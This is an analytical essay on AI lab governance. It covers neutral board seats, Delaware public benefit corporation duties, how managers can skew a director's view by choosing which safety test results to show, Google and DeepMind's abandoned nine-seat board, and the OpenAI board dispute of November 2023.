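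Judge Gropper (2009) refused five such requests in *In re General Growth Properties, Inc*. Dismissing the old managers broke no rule, because the subsidiaries' governing documents didn't forbid it, as Gibson Dunn (2009) explains. Holland & Knight (2009) described the replacements as an ordinary use of shareholders' rights. Gropper also thought the new managers were better qualified, since the old ones had little or no real estate experience.

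The lenders would probably have lost even if the original managers had stayed. The documents told independent managers to consider the interests of the company, including its creditors, but only as far as the law permitted, and gave them a duty of loyalty like a Delaware corporate director's. Witnesses for the lenders had believed creditors' interests would come first, according to an analysis published by Mondaq (2009). Gropper held that because the subsidiaries were solvent, their managers had to consider the shareholders. He wrote that the lenders were mistaken if they thought an independent manager could serve "solely for the purpose of voting 'no'" on a lender's behalf. Ropes & Gray (2009) notes that the managers could even weigh the interests of the whole group, which further helped the parent.

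The lenders had therefore relied on a director whom someone else could replace and who owed a duty to someone else. The model startup contract solves the removal problem by requiring both sides' consent, but it does not change the director's duty. A mission body that obtained a neutral seat on an ordinary company's board and expected the director to block dangerous releases would be in much the same position as those lenders, because the seat protects only the people its occupant is required to protect under the law or the company's own documents.

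The ruling has limits. It came from a bankruptcy court applying Delaware law, and most of the subsidiaries were limited liability companies. The founding agreements of such companies can change managers' duties almost freely, so the lenders could have bargained for much clearer wording. Corporations have less freedom to change these duties, which is one reason AI labs have turned to a different company form.

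### What a public benefit corporation changes

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both public benefit corporations. Section 365 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires their directors to balance profit, the interests of people the company affects, and the public purpose in its charter, but does not rank or weight the three.

A public benefit corporation's duty suits a neutral director better than the ordinary duty does. In the release dispute, the best decision was 25 when the public's stake was three times as large as the investors'. An ordinary director who voted for 25 would have to argue that caution eventually benefits stockholders, while a public benefit corporation's director could justify the vote by its effect on the public.

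But she can also vote for 90. Under section 365, a balancing decision satisfies her duty if she is informed and disinterested and the decision is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". In a dispute over how long to test a new system, almost any answer that serious people defend would pass. The duty requires her to consider the mission and lets her put it first in a particular vote, but doesn't require her to put it first. She can't lawfully disregard the investors' financial interests altogether, although a court would struggle to detect it if she did. Morley and colleagues likewise write that the form "allows" Anthropic's board to pursue its mission together with profit.

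Few people can enforce even this balancing duty. Section 367 limits these lawsuits to stockholders who together own at least 2% of the company's shares, which could mean about $6 billion of stock at a private lab worth $300 billion. Once a company lists on a national stock exchange, $2 million of stock is enough, so a public offering would let far more people sue. People who might be harmed by an AI system can't sue under this section unless they own enough stock, and directors owe them no duty on account of their interest in the public benefit.

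The mission body may not qualify either. Morley and colleagues report that Anthropic's trust holds few special shares, so it probably couldn't reach 2% without help from other stockholders. A nonprofit with a large stake would qualify easily. Most other stockholders bought their shares to make money, so a neutral director who worries about lawsuits has somewhat more reason to fear voting for the mission than against it.

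Outsiders may not know what to object to anyway. A public benefit corporation must report on its public benefit to its stockholders at least every two years, but it need not publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require it.

A court is also unlikely to object if a lab pays its neutral director in shares. Owning stock in a public benefit corporation does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest in a balancing decision, unless it would create one at an ordinary company. Delaware judges have even praised directors' ownership of common stock because it aligns their interests with those of the stockholders they serve.

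### What a charter could add

A lab's founding documents can require more of directors than section 365 does. Delaware companies may excuse their directors from paying damages for careless decisions, but not for disloyal ones. Failing to balance interests as section 365 requires does not count as disloyalty when the director has no conflict of interest, "unless the certificate of incorporation so provides". A lab that added this provision would expose its directors to personal liability and have more trouble recruiting a neutral director. Even then, only stockholders could sue her.

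A more direct approach is to change whose interests directors may consider. The Delaware Code puts a company under its board's direction except where its charter says otherwise. OpenAI's operating company has used this exception. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), an agreement with OpenAI about its restructuring, the company's charter requires directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, not stockholders' financial interests or anything else. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the same commitment among its conditions for not objecting.

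This clause is much closer to what a mission body would want from a neutral seat. The neutral director would remain neutral on budgets, hiring and fundraising, but on safety the charter would forbid her to trade off the mission against investors' returns. The investor directors would have the same obligation, at least formally.

No court appears to have tested such a clause. Laster, citing the same part of the Delaware Code in *Trados*, wrote that any change to directors' duties must be explicit, but he declined to say whether such a change would work. OpenAI's clause is explicit and has unusual support, because the attorney general can take disputes over the agreement to a court in San Francisco, and OpenAI's nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in the company's mission. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, which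 in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. A lab without a nonprofit parent could copy the clause but probably couldn't get the same oversight from public officials.

The hardest part to draft is the boundary between safety decisions and commercial ones. Not For Private Gain, a campaign group that followed the restructuring, welcomed the clause and noted that "safety and security issues" include every decision by members of the nonprofit's safety committee. If the committee hasn't acted, investor directors could call an early release a commercial decision while mission directors called it a safety decision. On an evenly split board, the neutral director would decide which it was, and therefore whether she could consider investors' financial interests.

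Setting money aside doesn't settle the vote either. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most work, benefits all of humanity. That includes distributing the technology as well as developing it safely. A director who considered only the mission could still vote for an early release, reasoning that people would benefit from having the system sooner.

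## Can a neutral director judge what only the company knows?

A neutral director can know whom she serves and still not know whether a new system is safe to release. She needs test results to judge that, and the people who run the tests usually work for the managers who want the release. She also has commitments outside the company, and she decides the question only when the other directors are split. Managers can change her vote by choosing what she sees, without bribes, threats or false statements.

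### Three passes

Suppose a lab has trained a new model that, judging by past models, has a 20% chance of being seriously flawed. A flawed model passes each safety test 60% of the time and a sound one 95% of the time, and the result of one test does not affect the next. The managers show the neutral director three tests, all of which the model passed.

Of 1,000 such models, 200 would be flawed, and about 43 of those would pass three tests in a row. About 686 of the 800 sound models would also pass all three. So 43 of the 729 models that pass all three would be flawed, and the director should put the risk near 6%.

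Now suppose she learns that the lab ran five tests and two failed. About 69 of the flawed models and 17 of the sound ones would fail exactly two of five tests, so the risk is 69 in 86, or 80%. If she votes to delay any model with more than a 25% chance of a serious flaw, she changes her vote once she learns the two missing results.

The managers didn't need unusual luck. A flawed model takes five tests, on average, to collect three passes.

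| What the director hears | Chance that the model is flawed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% |
| The lab ran three tests and all passed | 6% |
| The lab ran five tests and two failed | 80% |
| Two tests failed, with no word of any others | 94% |
| The lab ran twenty tests and two failed | 0.4% |

The last two rows show that a worried safety team can mislead her just as badly. Two failures look damning alone, but a flawed model would typically fail eight tests out of twenty and a sound one would fail one, so two in twenty is good news. (Real tests overlap, so each result would tell her less than it does here, in both directions.)

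Suspecting selective reporting helps the director only a little. If she knows that the managers will run five tests and show her any three that passed, she would put the risk at about 15% after seeing three passes, because a flawed model passes at least three of five tests about two-thirds of the time. She would still vote for release, and the same suspicion would make her overestimate the risk at a lab that really had run only three tests.

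The director could treat every missing result as a failure. Managers who expected that would show her every result, since hiding one would gain them nothing. But she would need to know how many results to expect, and only the company can tell her that.

In the release dispute, both blocs' proposals followed the director's preferred point, which would move if she changed her mind about how dangerous the model is. A bloc that controls the evidence she sees can therefore have as much influence as one that controls her nomination, and the other bloc would find this much harder to notice.

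### Why managers tell a watchful board less

*A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira 2005; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2007) explains why a chief executive might withhold information from a board. Boards advise the chief executive, who likes this because good advice makes the company more valuable and leaves him in charge. They also police him by blocking his plans and imposing their own, so he loses control and perhaps the respect of his staff. A board does both jobs better when it is well informed, and much of its information comes from him.

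Their model runs as follows:

1. Shareholders choose how independent the board will be. A more independent board finds it easier to police the chief executive, so it does more of it.
2. The company faces an unusual decision. The chief executive learns something relevant to it, which the board may have no other way of learning, and decides whether to share it.
3. The board does some research of its own and decides how hard to push for the project it prefers.
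4. If the board succeeds, it picks the project. Otherwise the chief executive picks, after hearing the board's advice.

A chief executive who shares what he knows gets better advice from the board, but he also shows it what the alternatives are, which makes it more likely to overrule him. Once the board is independent enough, he stops sharing. Shareholders may then do better with a friendlier board because he will tell it more, even though it monitors him less.

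Both blocs want a neutral director who will oppose either of them when necessary, but that willingness gives a chief executive reason to tell her less. A mission body that insists on the toughest candidate may therefore choose the one the chief executive would tell the least.

The model is purely theoretical, with no data behind it, and it assumes the chief executive either shares what he knows or doesn't. A lab's managers can do better by sharing only the good results. If they tell the neutral director nothing, her estimate of the risk stays at 20%, but if they show her three passed tests, it drops to 6%. A chief executive who is fighting the mission bloc needs her vote, so he may well send her a lot of material that is all encouraging. For an AI lab, this is probably a bigger problem than silence.

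Adams and Ferreira also explain why the board doesn't simply punish a chief executive who withholds information. They say directors spend so little time at the company that they "may not know what information they need". Sometimes the chief executive also has nothing to report, and a board that punished silence would punish him then too.

### Outsiders at companies that are hard to understand

*When are outside directors effective?* (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, 2010) found that outside directors do more good at companies that outsiders can easily understand, as we would expect if information matters this much. At companies that are hard to understand, adding outside directors makes performance worse.

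Tests like this usually have trouble separating cause from effect. A company in trouble may bring in outsiders, which makes the outsiders look as if they caused the trouble. Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach's survey of the field suggests that many board studies mix up what directors do with why the company picked them. Duchin and colleagues got around much of this by using a change in the law. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required the audit committees of American public companies to consist entirely of independent directors, and new stock exchange rules required most of the board to be independent. Some companies already complied and others had to add outsiders, so the researchers could compare the two groups.

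The details come from Duchin and colleagues' 2007 draft, which covers 2,897 companies from 1996 to 2005. In 2000, 36% of the companies in the sample fell short of the coming rules. To measure how hard it was for an outsider to understand a company, they used the number of stock analysts who forecast its profits, the size of the analysts' errors, and how much the analysts disagreed.

| Effect of raising outsiders' share of the board by one standard deviation | Companies that are hard to understand | Companies that are easy to understand |
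|---|---|---|
| Yearly earnings per dollar of assets | 2.2 cents lower | 1.6 cents higher |
| Market value relative to the book value of assets | 17.8% lower | 11% higher |

On average the two effects roughly cancelled out, which may be why earlier researchers had found so little.

AI labs are probably among the harder companies for outsiders to judge, though analysts' forecasts are a crude guide to that. They reflect how hard it is to predict a company's profits, whereas the neutral director has to judge whether a model is dangerous. The study also measures success in money, and a mission body might welcome an outsider who lowered profits by insisting on more testing. But Duchin and colleagues explain their results by saying that poorly informed directors push companies in the wrong direction, and a director who can't tell which models are dangerous will delay harmless ones and release dangerous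 ones.

The companies seem to have known some of this already, since those that were harder to understand had fewer outsiders on their boards. So a lab's managers might have an honest reason to resist a neutral seat, as well as the obvious dishonest one.

Outside directors helped at companies where information was easy to get, which is encouraging for anyone who still wants a neutral director. This finding comes from comparing different companies, so it doesn't prove that making one company easier to understand would make its outside directors more useful, but it is a good reason to try.

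### Learning about it from the news

Helen Toner was a director of OpenAI's nonprofit until November 2023. In May 2026, jurors in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI watched her video testimony. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) reports her saying that the board heard about ChatGPT's launch through social media, not from the company's leaders. "I was used to the board not being ... informed about things," she said.

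Toner helped dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, shortly before a new board took over, and Musk was using her evidence to argue that OpenAI had hidden important decisions from its directors. Neither had much reason to play the story down. There is also a fairly innocent explanation, which is that OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free research preview and its managers may have thought it too minor to mention to the board. That should worry a mission body more than deliberate concealment would, because a board that relies on managers to decide what is important can miss the most important product launch in the company's history.

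The Wall Street Journal's owners had tried to prevent this kind of thing with a formal agreement. When Rupert Murdoch's News Corp bought the paper's parent company, Dow Jones, in 2007, the Bancroft family, which had controlled Dow Jones for a century, agreed to sell only if a special committee was set up to protect the paper's editors. The committee had five members, each paid $100,000 a year (Fox Business, *Dow Jones panel concerned about hacking scandal*). They included a former head of the Associated Press and a co-founder of MIT's Media Lab (Poynter, 2011), much the sort of people a lab might want in a neutral seat. Their main power was a veto over hiring and firing top editors.

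In April 2008 the managing editor, Marcus Brauchli, resigned after less than a year in the job. Murdoch first told the committee by telephone on April 21, according to the wire report *Wall St. Journal editor's resignation questioned*. *Time* magazine broke the story that evening, and Dow Jones announced the resignation the next day. In a chronology that Talking Biz News quotes, the committee complained that being told after the fact "failed to meet the letter and the spirit of the agreement".

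Brauchli disagreed, saying he had no duty to report a voluntary resignation. The agreement did go well beyond dismissal, including changes to an editor's duties, authority and place of work, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *The WSJ's Committee That Failed*. But nobody had planned for an editor who would lose much of his power and then agree to leave in return for money, as Columbia Journalism Review says Brauchli did.

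By then the committee could do very little. It decided there was "no practical way to 'unresign' Brauchli". It called the process unacceptable, and the publisher apologized. The committee then approved Murdoch's choice of successor, Robert Thomson, though it had been concerned about Thomson's part in Brauchli's exit. WARC, a marketing trade publication, dismissed the committee's response as a token reprimand.

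That may be too harsh. The committee concluded that editorial integrity had played no part in Brauchli's exit, so it might have let him go even with a month's notice. But the late notice meant it couldn't refuse while refusing was still easy. A neutral director who hears about a release the day before the announcement, with customers waiting, is in a similar position. The problem is worse if the lab plans to publish the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because nobody can recall them afterwards.

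### Documents, staff and outside tests

A right to see the company's documents is of limited use to a director who doesn't know what to ask for. Delaware law already gives every director this right for purposes reasonably related to the job. Toner presumably had it at OpenAI and could have used it to ask about ChatGPT, but she didn't know the launch was coming.

Requiring the company to report would help a neutral director more than giving her a right to ask. Suppose the lab must log each safety test before running it, and she can read the log. If the log lists five tests and managers show her only three passes, she will know that two results are missing. The log would have to cover informal trials too, or managers could try the tests quietly first and log only those they expected to pass.

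Releases need a similar rule about timing, and the Dow Jones case suggests that a list of events requiring notice will always miss one. It would be safer to bar any release until the neutral director has had, for instance, 21 days with the full test record. Managers who forgot to tell her would then delay their own release.

A neutral director who has all the documents still has to read them, and one or two technically trained assistants could help her get through far more. That would directly reduce the difficulty of getting information, which Duchin and colleagues found to matter. She should hire the assistants herself, from a budget fixed for her whole term, since assistants on loan from the managers would have the managers' incentives. Adams and Ferreira's argument suggests that a chief executive who sees her building an inspection team may tell her less. At a lab with a proper log, that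 drawback seems acceptable.

A neutral director could also talk directly to the lab's safety teams, who know how many tests the lab ran. But the managers whose release they might delay decide their pay and promotions. Regularly scheduled private meetings would protect them somewhat, because no one would have to request one and seem to be making an accusation. The director would also have to ask a worried researcher about the tests that passed as well as those that failed.

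Many boards hand such work to a committee. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee made up of Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). A committee gives outsiders a regular place to ask questions, but both men made their careers outside AI research and will depend heavily on information from staff. *The Changing Nature of Corporate Board Activity* raises the possibility that committees made up only of independent directors work less well when those directors lack information, and that time spent on committee work leaves fewer chances to question managers.

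Outside evaluators can report to directors without going through the managers. Suppose an evaluator runs two new tests and gives both results directly to the suspicious director who put the risk at 15%. If the model passes both, her estimate falls to about 6%. If it fails one, her estimate rises to 46%, and if it fails both, to 92%, so any failure would make her vote for delay. Two tests aren't many, since about a third of flawed models would pass both, but two honest results are still more useful to her than three chosen by the managers.

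This depends on who hires the evaluator. An evaluator who hopes for another contract from the managers has the same incentive as the arbitrators who came to favor the brokerage firms. The neutral director, or the two blocs together, should choose the evaluator, and the results should go to the whole board. Evaluators inside labs are becoming a realistic option. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's stock market filing as a commitment to host them even if its competitors don't, though the company wants other measures for slowing AI development to apply across the industry.

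### Letting the blocs argue

A neutral director also has two groups of colleagues who want her vote. If the investor directors show her the three passes, the mission directors will show her the two failures. Together, these give her the full record and a risk of 80%. If there were twenty tests, the investors would have good reason to show her the other fifteen passes too. This works even if neither side is fair, as long as each is free to show her what the other left out.

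Debate between the investor and mission directors is probably the simplest safeguard, and a board controlled by one bloc wouldn't have it, but it works only if somebody with a reason to speak up has seen the evidence. If managers withhold information from the whole board, as Toner says OpenAI's did, neither bloc can raise concerns about a launch it hasn't heard of. Investor directors may also know more than mission directors, because managers raising money talk to their firms constantly. A lab could partly address this by requiring managers to share with every director anything they give one director about a disputed release.

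The neutral director must also be able to follow the argument. If the blocs disagree about whether a test measures anything real and she can't judge for herself, she will tend to believe the side she trusts more, and her leanings will again decide her vote. Her own technical staff would be most useful here, since they could tell her which side is wrong.

### What Anthropic's trustees can ask for

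The trustees who elect most of Anthropic's directors rely on a contract for information, because they aren't directors themselves and don't have a director's right to documents. As Morley and colleagues described it in 2023, the contract lets them request any information or resources "reasonably appropriate" to the trust's purpose. The company may refuse for reasons such as protecting customers' confidential information or avoiding an expense or effort that is clearly unreasonable and far exceeds the benefit to the trust.

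These two grounds for refusal are fairly narrow. Test results on an unreleased model don't contain customer secrets, and handing over an existing report takes almost no effort. A request for new safety tests would be easier to refuse, because they take staff and computing power. But Morley and colleagues offer the grounds as examples, so there may be others, and the company is presumably the first to decide whether one applies.

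The terms may also have changed. Shortly before Anthropic filed its registration documents in October 2026, a Wall Street Journal article, published in German by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), reported that the company had not disclosed the rules governing the trust. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) noted the same month, in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, that the trust agreement wasn't public and the trust didn't have to file anything about it.

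Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the trust general authority to elect and remove a majority of the board. Trustees whose questions go unanswered can therefore replace the directors who let it happen, whereas a neutral director in the same position has only one vote.

Yet Adams and Ferreira's problem applies to the trustees almost exactly. Anthropic says the trustees advise the board and company leaders on AI's benefits and risks, but they also choose most of the directors who supervise those leaders. Managers might speak more freely to advisers without that power. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) adds that, according to the filing, the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management, so much of what they know about either must come from people they help to oversee.

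Under the 2023 terms, the company must give the trustees advance notice of certain key board actions that could materially affect the business or its organization. Morley and colleagues mention nothing else that the company must tell the trustees without being asked. The notice requirement wouldn't obviously cover a launch that managers treat as routine and never bring to the board, which seems to be how OpenAI's directors missed the launch of ChatGPT.

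## Why did Google and DeepMind's plan for three neutral seats fail?

Google and its London AI lab, DeepMind, talked for years about a board that neither would control, but never set one up. The plan failed before there were any neutral directors who could come to favor one side, probably mainly because Google already owned DeepMind and didn't need to share control.

The fullest account is Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine* (2026), which Colossus magazine excerpted as "Project Mario". Mallaby talked with DeepMind cofounder Demis Hassabis for more than thirty hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby's New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis*. Because he knows Hassabis's side of the story unusually well, his account is worth comparing with press reports from the time.

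### From nine seats to none

Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. According to Mallaby, the idea of a balanced board came from Google. In 2015 its deal chief suggested spinning DeepMind out with nine directors: three from DeepMind, three from Google's parent company, Alphabet, and three independents.

The plan was a larger version of the startup board. If the two blocs disagreed, each would need two of the three independents to win, which gives each independent more voting power than either bloc has per seat. But DeepMind itself, rather than a trust or foundation, would have filled the seats on the mission side. The independents would have settled disputes about safety as well as ordinary disputes between a subsidiary's managers and its parent, over budgets or who could use the lab's research. An independent might easily have sided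 with DeepMind on safety and with Alphabet on the ordinary disputes.

Google and DeepMind had a term sheet by 2016 and had discussed names for the neutral seats. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, objected that AI was central to Google. DeepMind's leaders planned to leave with outside funding. Another term sheet in 2018, for a partial spin-out, also failed.

*What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) summarizes a Wall Street Journal article saying that Alphabet called off the talks in late April 2021. DeepMind's leaders had proposed several options, including a partial spin-out and a legal structure that nonprofit groups use. Nonprofits generally have no shareholders, so that structure could have left Alphabet with fewer rights than under the nine-seat board plan. Singh reports that an ethics board staffed mostly with Google executives would review DeepMind's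 work instead.

Alphabet would have held three of the nine board seats under the 2015 plan, but its executives held most of the seats on the board that replaced it.

### What Google would have given up

DeepMind was a separate legal entity within Alphabet, so it could have had its own board without being spun out. But a company's sole shareholder can normally elect and dismiss every director. Unless Alphabet gave up that power in a binding contract or in DeepMind's founding documents, it could have removed the three independent directors if it disliked their votes.

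People can easily underestimate what Alphabet would have given up. The table assumes that the two blocs disagree, that every director votes and that the independents decide separately.

| Chance that each independent sides with Alphabet | Alphabet wins with one independent (3-3-1) | Alphabet wins with three independents (3-3-3) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 60% | 65% |
| 70% | 70% | 78% |
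| 90% | 90% | 97% |

As sole owner, Alphabet could win every dispute it cared about. Even if each of the three independent directors agreed with it 70% of the time, it would have lost more than one in five. Having three neutral seats instead of one also magnifies any leaning the directors share. If all three leaned 60-40 toward DeepMind, DeepMind would have won about 65% of the disputes, so Google had some reason to care a lot about who they were.

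In return, Alphabet would have received very little that it didn't already have. A startup's investors accept a neutral director because the founders won't sell them shares otherwise. Google had already bought its DeepMind shares in 2014. The Verge Today's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* describes it as covering the lab's large losses while badly wanting to make money from its researchers.

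The main difficulty with this explanation is that Google's own deal chief suggested the plan. Sharing control may have become a worse deal for Alphabet after that. In 2015 DeepMind could pass for an expensive research project that might do well at arm's length, so Alphabet had little to lose by promising to share control of it. The more Google's products depended on AI, the more harm losing a vote would do, which is essentially Pichai's objection. The offer may also have been a way to keep DeepMind's founders happy without anyone having to sign anything final.

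Later events fit the first possibility. In April 2023, two years after the talks ended, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI team, Google Brain. Google DeepMind (2023) announced that the merger and other changes would "accelerate our progress in AI". If DeepMind had been spun out with three Alphabet directors on a board of nine, it could have refused the merger.

### Doubts about the independents

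According to Mallaby, Google's leaders also doubted that independent directors would have sound incentives, and their example was the panel of outside reviewers that DeepMind Health, the lab's medical arm, had set up in 2016. Google co-founder Sergey Brin was among those who complained about the panel.

The doubt has some basis. An outsider with no stake in a company loses nothing when the company misses an opportunity, and may earn public credit for being strict. But the panel was odd evidence for that doubt, because its members did not sit on a company board and had no votes.

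Suleyman picked the nine reviewers. He wrote in the report of the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) that he had not known any of them beforehand, and that he wanted people "who could be angry and critical". Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament, chaired the panel. The reviewers signed no secrecy agreements, could talk to the press whenever they liked, and had £50,000 a year to hire experts without asking the company. The reviewers' only obligation was to publish an annual report.

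The reviewers had much of what a neutral director would need to stay informed, including their own budget, but they had no power to stop anything. They used the budget to commission a legal opinion and a security review, which found some minor vulnerabilities that DeepMind Health then dealt with.

The second report of the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) is critical but not reckless. The reviewers praised the company's work with patients and wrote that they did not believe it had a hidden agenda. They noticed that DeepMind promised on its website never to connect patient data to Google accounts or services, but its breast-screening project used a Google cloud service. They accepted that the cloud service was secure and asked the company to explain the promise in simple language.

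More awkwardly, the reviewers asked how far DeepMind Health could "insulate itself against Alphabet instructing them" to break its promises, and what a new chief executive might undo. They recommended finding ways to make public commitments hold through a change of leadership or a decision by the owners. An owner would understandably dislike this. The talks over DeepMind's own board were about roughly the same question.

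King (2018) wrote in *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018* that the reviewers' "robust challenges make us better". Five months later, Hassabis, Suleyman and King (2018) announced in *Scaling Streams with Google* that the team behind Streams, DeepMind Health's app for doctors and nurses, would join Google. Silicon UK's *Google To Take Over Controversial NHS App* reports that the company then scrapped the review panel, at least in its existing form, saying it was too focused on the UK for an international business.

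Google may have had innocent reasons for disbanding the panel, since a group of mostly British health experts would be a strange overseer for a worldwide product. But the reviewers had asked what would happen to promises if the owner changed its mind, and their panel was the first thing to go. Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI* adds that members had questioned their access to information, the power of their recommendations and whether DeepMind could stay independent of Google. In 2017 the panel had described "almost unfettered access", so either the access got worse or members disagreed about it.

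As an argument against the nine-seat board, the panel proves little, because it differed from that board in the ways that shape incentives:

- **Selection.** DeepMind alone chose the reviewers. Under the 2018 rules, the chair and a company representative would nominate new ones, and DeepMind's Head of Applied AI would make the final decision. With a true neutral seat, Alphabet could have refused anyone it thought unsound.
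- **Duty.** The reviewers had promised to scrutinize the company. Directors must act for it, and answer for the results.
- **Voice.** Publishing was the reviewers' only means of influence, so their disagreements with the company were bound to be public. A director can win an argument in private.

Google's leaders could reasonably have concluded that outsiders chosen by DeepMind would embarrass Alphabet. But they could have addressed that by demanding an equal say in choosing the independent directors and a joint veto over them. They dropped the plan instead, which suggests that control mattered more to them than doubts about incentives.

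### Changes at the top

While the talks dragged on, Larry Page, Google's other founder, stepped down as Alphabet's chief executive in December 2019. Pichai, who had objected that AI was central to Google, replaced him and now ran both companies. Suleyman went on leave from DeepMind in 2019 and moved to a job at Google around the end of that year.

These changes can't fully explain the failure, since Pichai had objected years earlier and the talks went on for more than a year after his promotion. But they do show that a term sheet is weak protection. The parties had at least two, and neither became a contract. A mission body in the same position would want the binding documents signed while the deal's supporters are still in their jobs.

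### When a lab could win such a seat

Startups settle board seats when they issue new shares because each side then has something the other wants. DeepMind's founders had this leverage before the 2014 sale, but afterwards they could only threaten to leave.

The founders' threat to leave was real, since a lab is worth much less without its researchers, and outside money would have made it more believable. But if they had left, Alphabet would have kept the company, its code and its computers, and the founders would have had to start again and persuade their staff to follow. They would then have been negotiating with new investors instead of Alphabet, so even a successful walkout wouldn't have produced the nine-seat board.

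Researchers have since left Google more freely. In one week of June 2026, Noam Shazeer, who co-led Google's Gemini models, left for OpenAI, and John Jumper, co-inventor of the protein-structure system AlphaFold, left for Anthropic, according to Fortune's *Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (2026). Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reports that Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left in August with several colleagues to start a company in which Google will invest. Google will deal with Dean's company as an investor, and investors usually accept neutral directors. It never had to deal with DeepMind's founders on those terms after 2014.

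A lab probably has its best chance of getting a neutral seat before it sells control, or during a funding round that investors badly want to join. An owner could still grant one later out of conviction or to keep its staff, but it could also let the talks continue until it no longer wanted to.

### Hassabis's verdict on a board that never sat

Hassabis has since lost faith in the idea. He told Mallaby that a governance board "probably wouldn't do the right thing", and he came to prefer taking part in Google's own decisions.

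He knows the subject well, and his worry is fair. Three eminent outsiders might have understood little about AI, or deferred to whichever side briefed them better. But the board never met, so his judgment can't have been based on how it behaved. When he said this, he was also working for the company that had refused him the arrangement. People in that position often decide, sometimes rightly, that what they were refused wasn't worth having.

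In 2022 Suleyman cofounded Inflection AI as a public benefit corporation, so that its legal form, rather than a balanced board, would protect its purpose. Two years later he and most of its staff left for Microsoft.

Events in August 2026 cast some doubt on Hassabis's alternative. He stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's former technology chief, took over daily operations and reports directly to Pichai, according to Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026). Employees disagreed about whether Hassabis had been promoted or demoted. Several engineers told Fortune they feared the firewall between DeepMind and Google was breaking down. Google disputes this and says DeepMind keeps its research autonomy.

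Hassabis may well have more influence as Alphabet's chief scientist than he had before, but Alphabet gave him that role and can change it. A truly neutral director's position would not have depended on Alphabet in that way.

Nobody ever took the three neutral seats, so there are no votes from which to guess how the independents would have voted. Fortune reports that DeepMind's staff have been fighting publicly with management over defense contracts, and a nine-seat board might have had to decide whether to sign them. One independent might have thought that a democracy's armed forces should have the best AI available, and another that a lab founded to benefit the world should stay out of weapons. Alphabet would have needed two of the three to win such a vote.

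## How neutral was the OpenAI board agreed in November 2023?

OpenAI's board got further than DeepMind's, in that two sides that no longer trusted each other agreed on three directors in November 2023, and those directors went on to make real decisions. Both sides accepted all three, which is the usual test of a neutral director. But one side had much more to lose if the talks failed, and the agreement gave nobody a lasting say over who would hold the seats.

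Much of the detail comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, its leaders and Microsoft, which went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. Musk, a cofounder of OpenAI, accused the others of abandoning its nonprofit mission. The technology news site GeekWire points out that his lawyers picked many of the documents that have become public. Most of the witnesses also had money or a reputation at stake.

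### Four votes out of six

The nonprofit that controlled OpenAI had a board of six members, listed in SiliconANGLE (2023). Three were executives: Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were outsiders: Toner, technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora.

On November 17, the three outsiders and Sutskever dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed Brockman from the board. They had exactly the four votes they needed, and the swing vote came from Sutskever, an OpenAI executive. If he had backed Altman, the vote would have tied and Altman would have kept his job.

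In *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, sworn testimony from October 2025, Sutskever described his part in Altman's removal. The independent directors had asked him for evidence, and he sent them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He kept it from Altman because he feared Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. Most of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and he didn't check some of her claims with the people they concerned. He called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience.

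Sutskever wasn't a dependable member of either camp. In October 2023 Toner published an article that he remembered as praising Anthropic, and at one point he supported asking her to leave the board. He publicly recanted three days after Altman's firing (Gordon, 2023, *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO*).

The quarrel wasn't simply between profit and mission, either. Microsoft had pledged $13 billion but had no director, and all six directors formally served the mission. Robison (2023), in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*, reports that Toner said soon afterwards that the issue was trust, not AI safety. Toner and McCauley complained mainly that Altman resisted oversight and kept things from them. Investors entered the dispute when Altman sought to return.

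### What each side could threaten

The four directors had enough votes to fire Altman but lacked the staff's support. About 700 employees threatened to quit unless the board reinstated him, and Microsoft offered them another place to work. By Saturday evening, a day after the firing, Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc. On Sunday night Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that he was prepared to hire Altman and key members of his team.

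Toner testified that this offer "changed the calculus for us" (quoted in Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). She said it made the employees' threat to leave much more believable, and so gave Altman more leverage.

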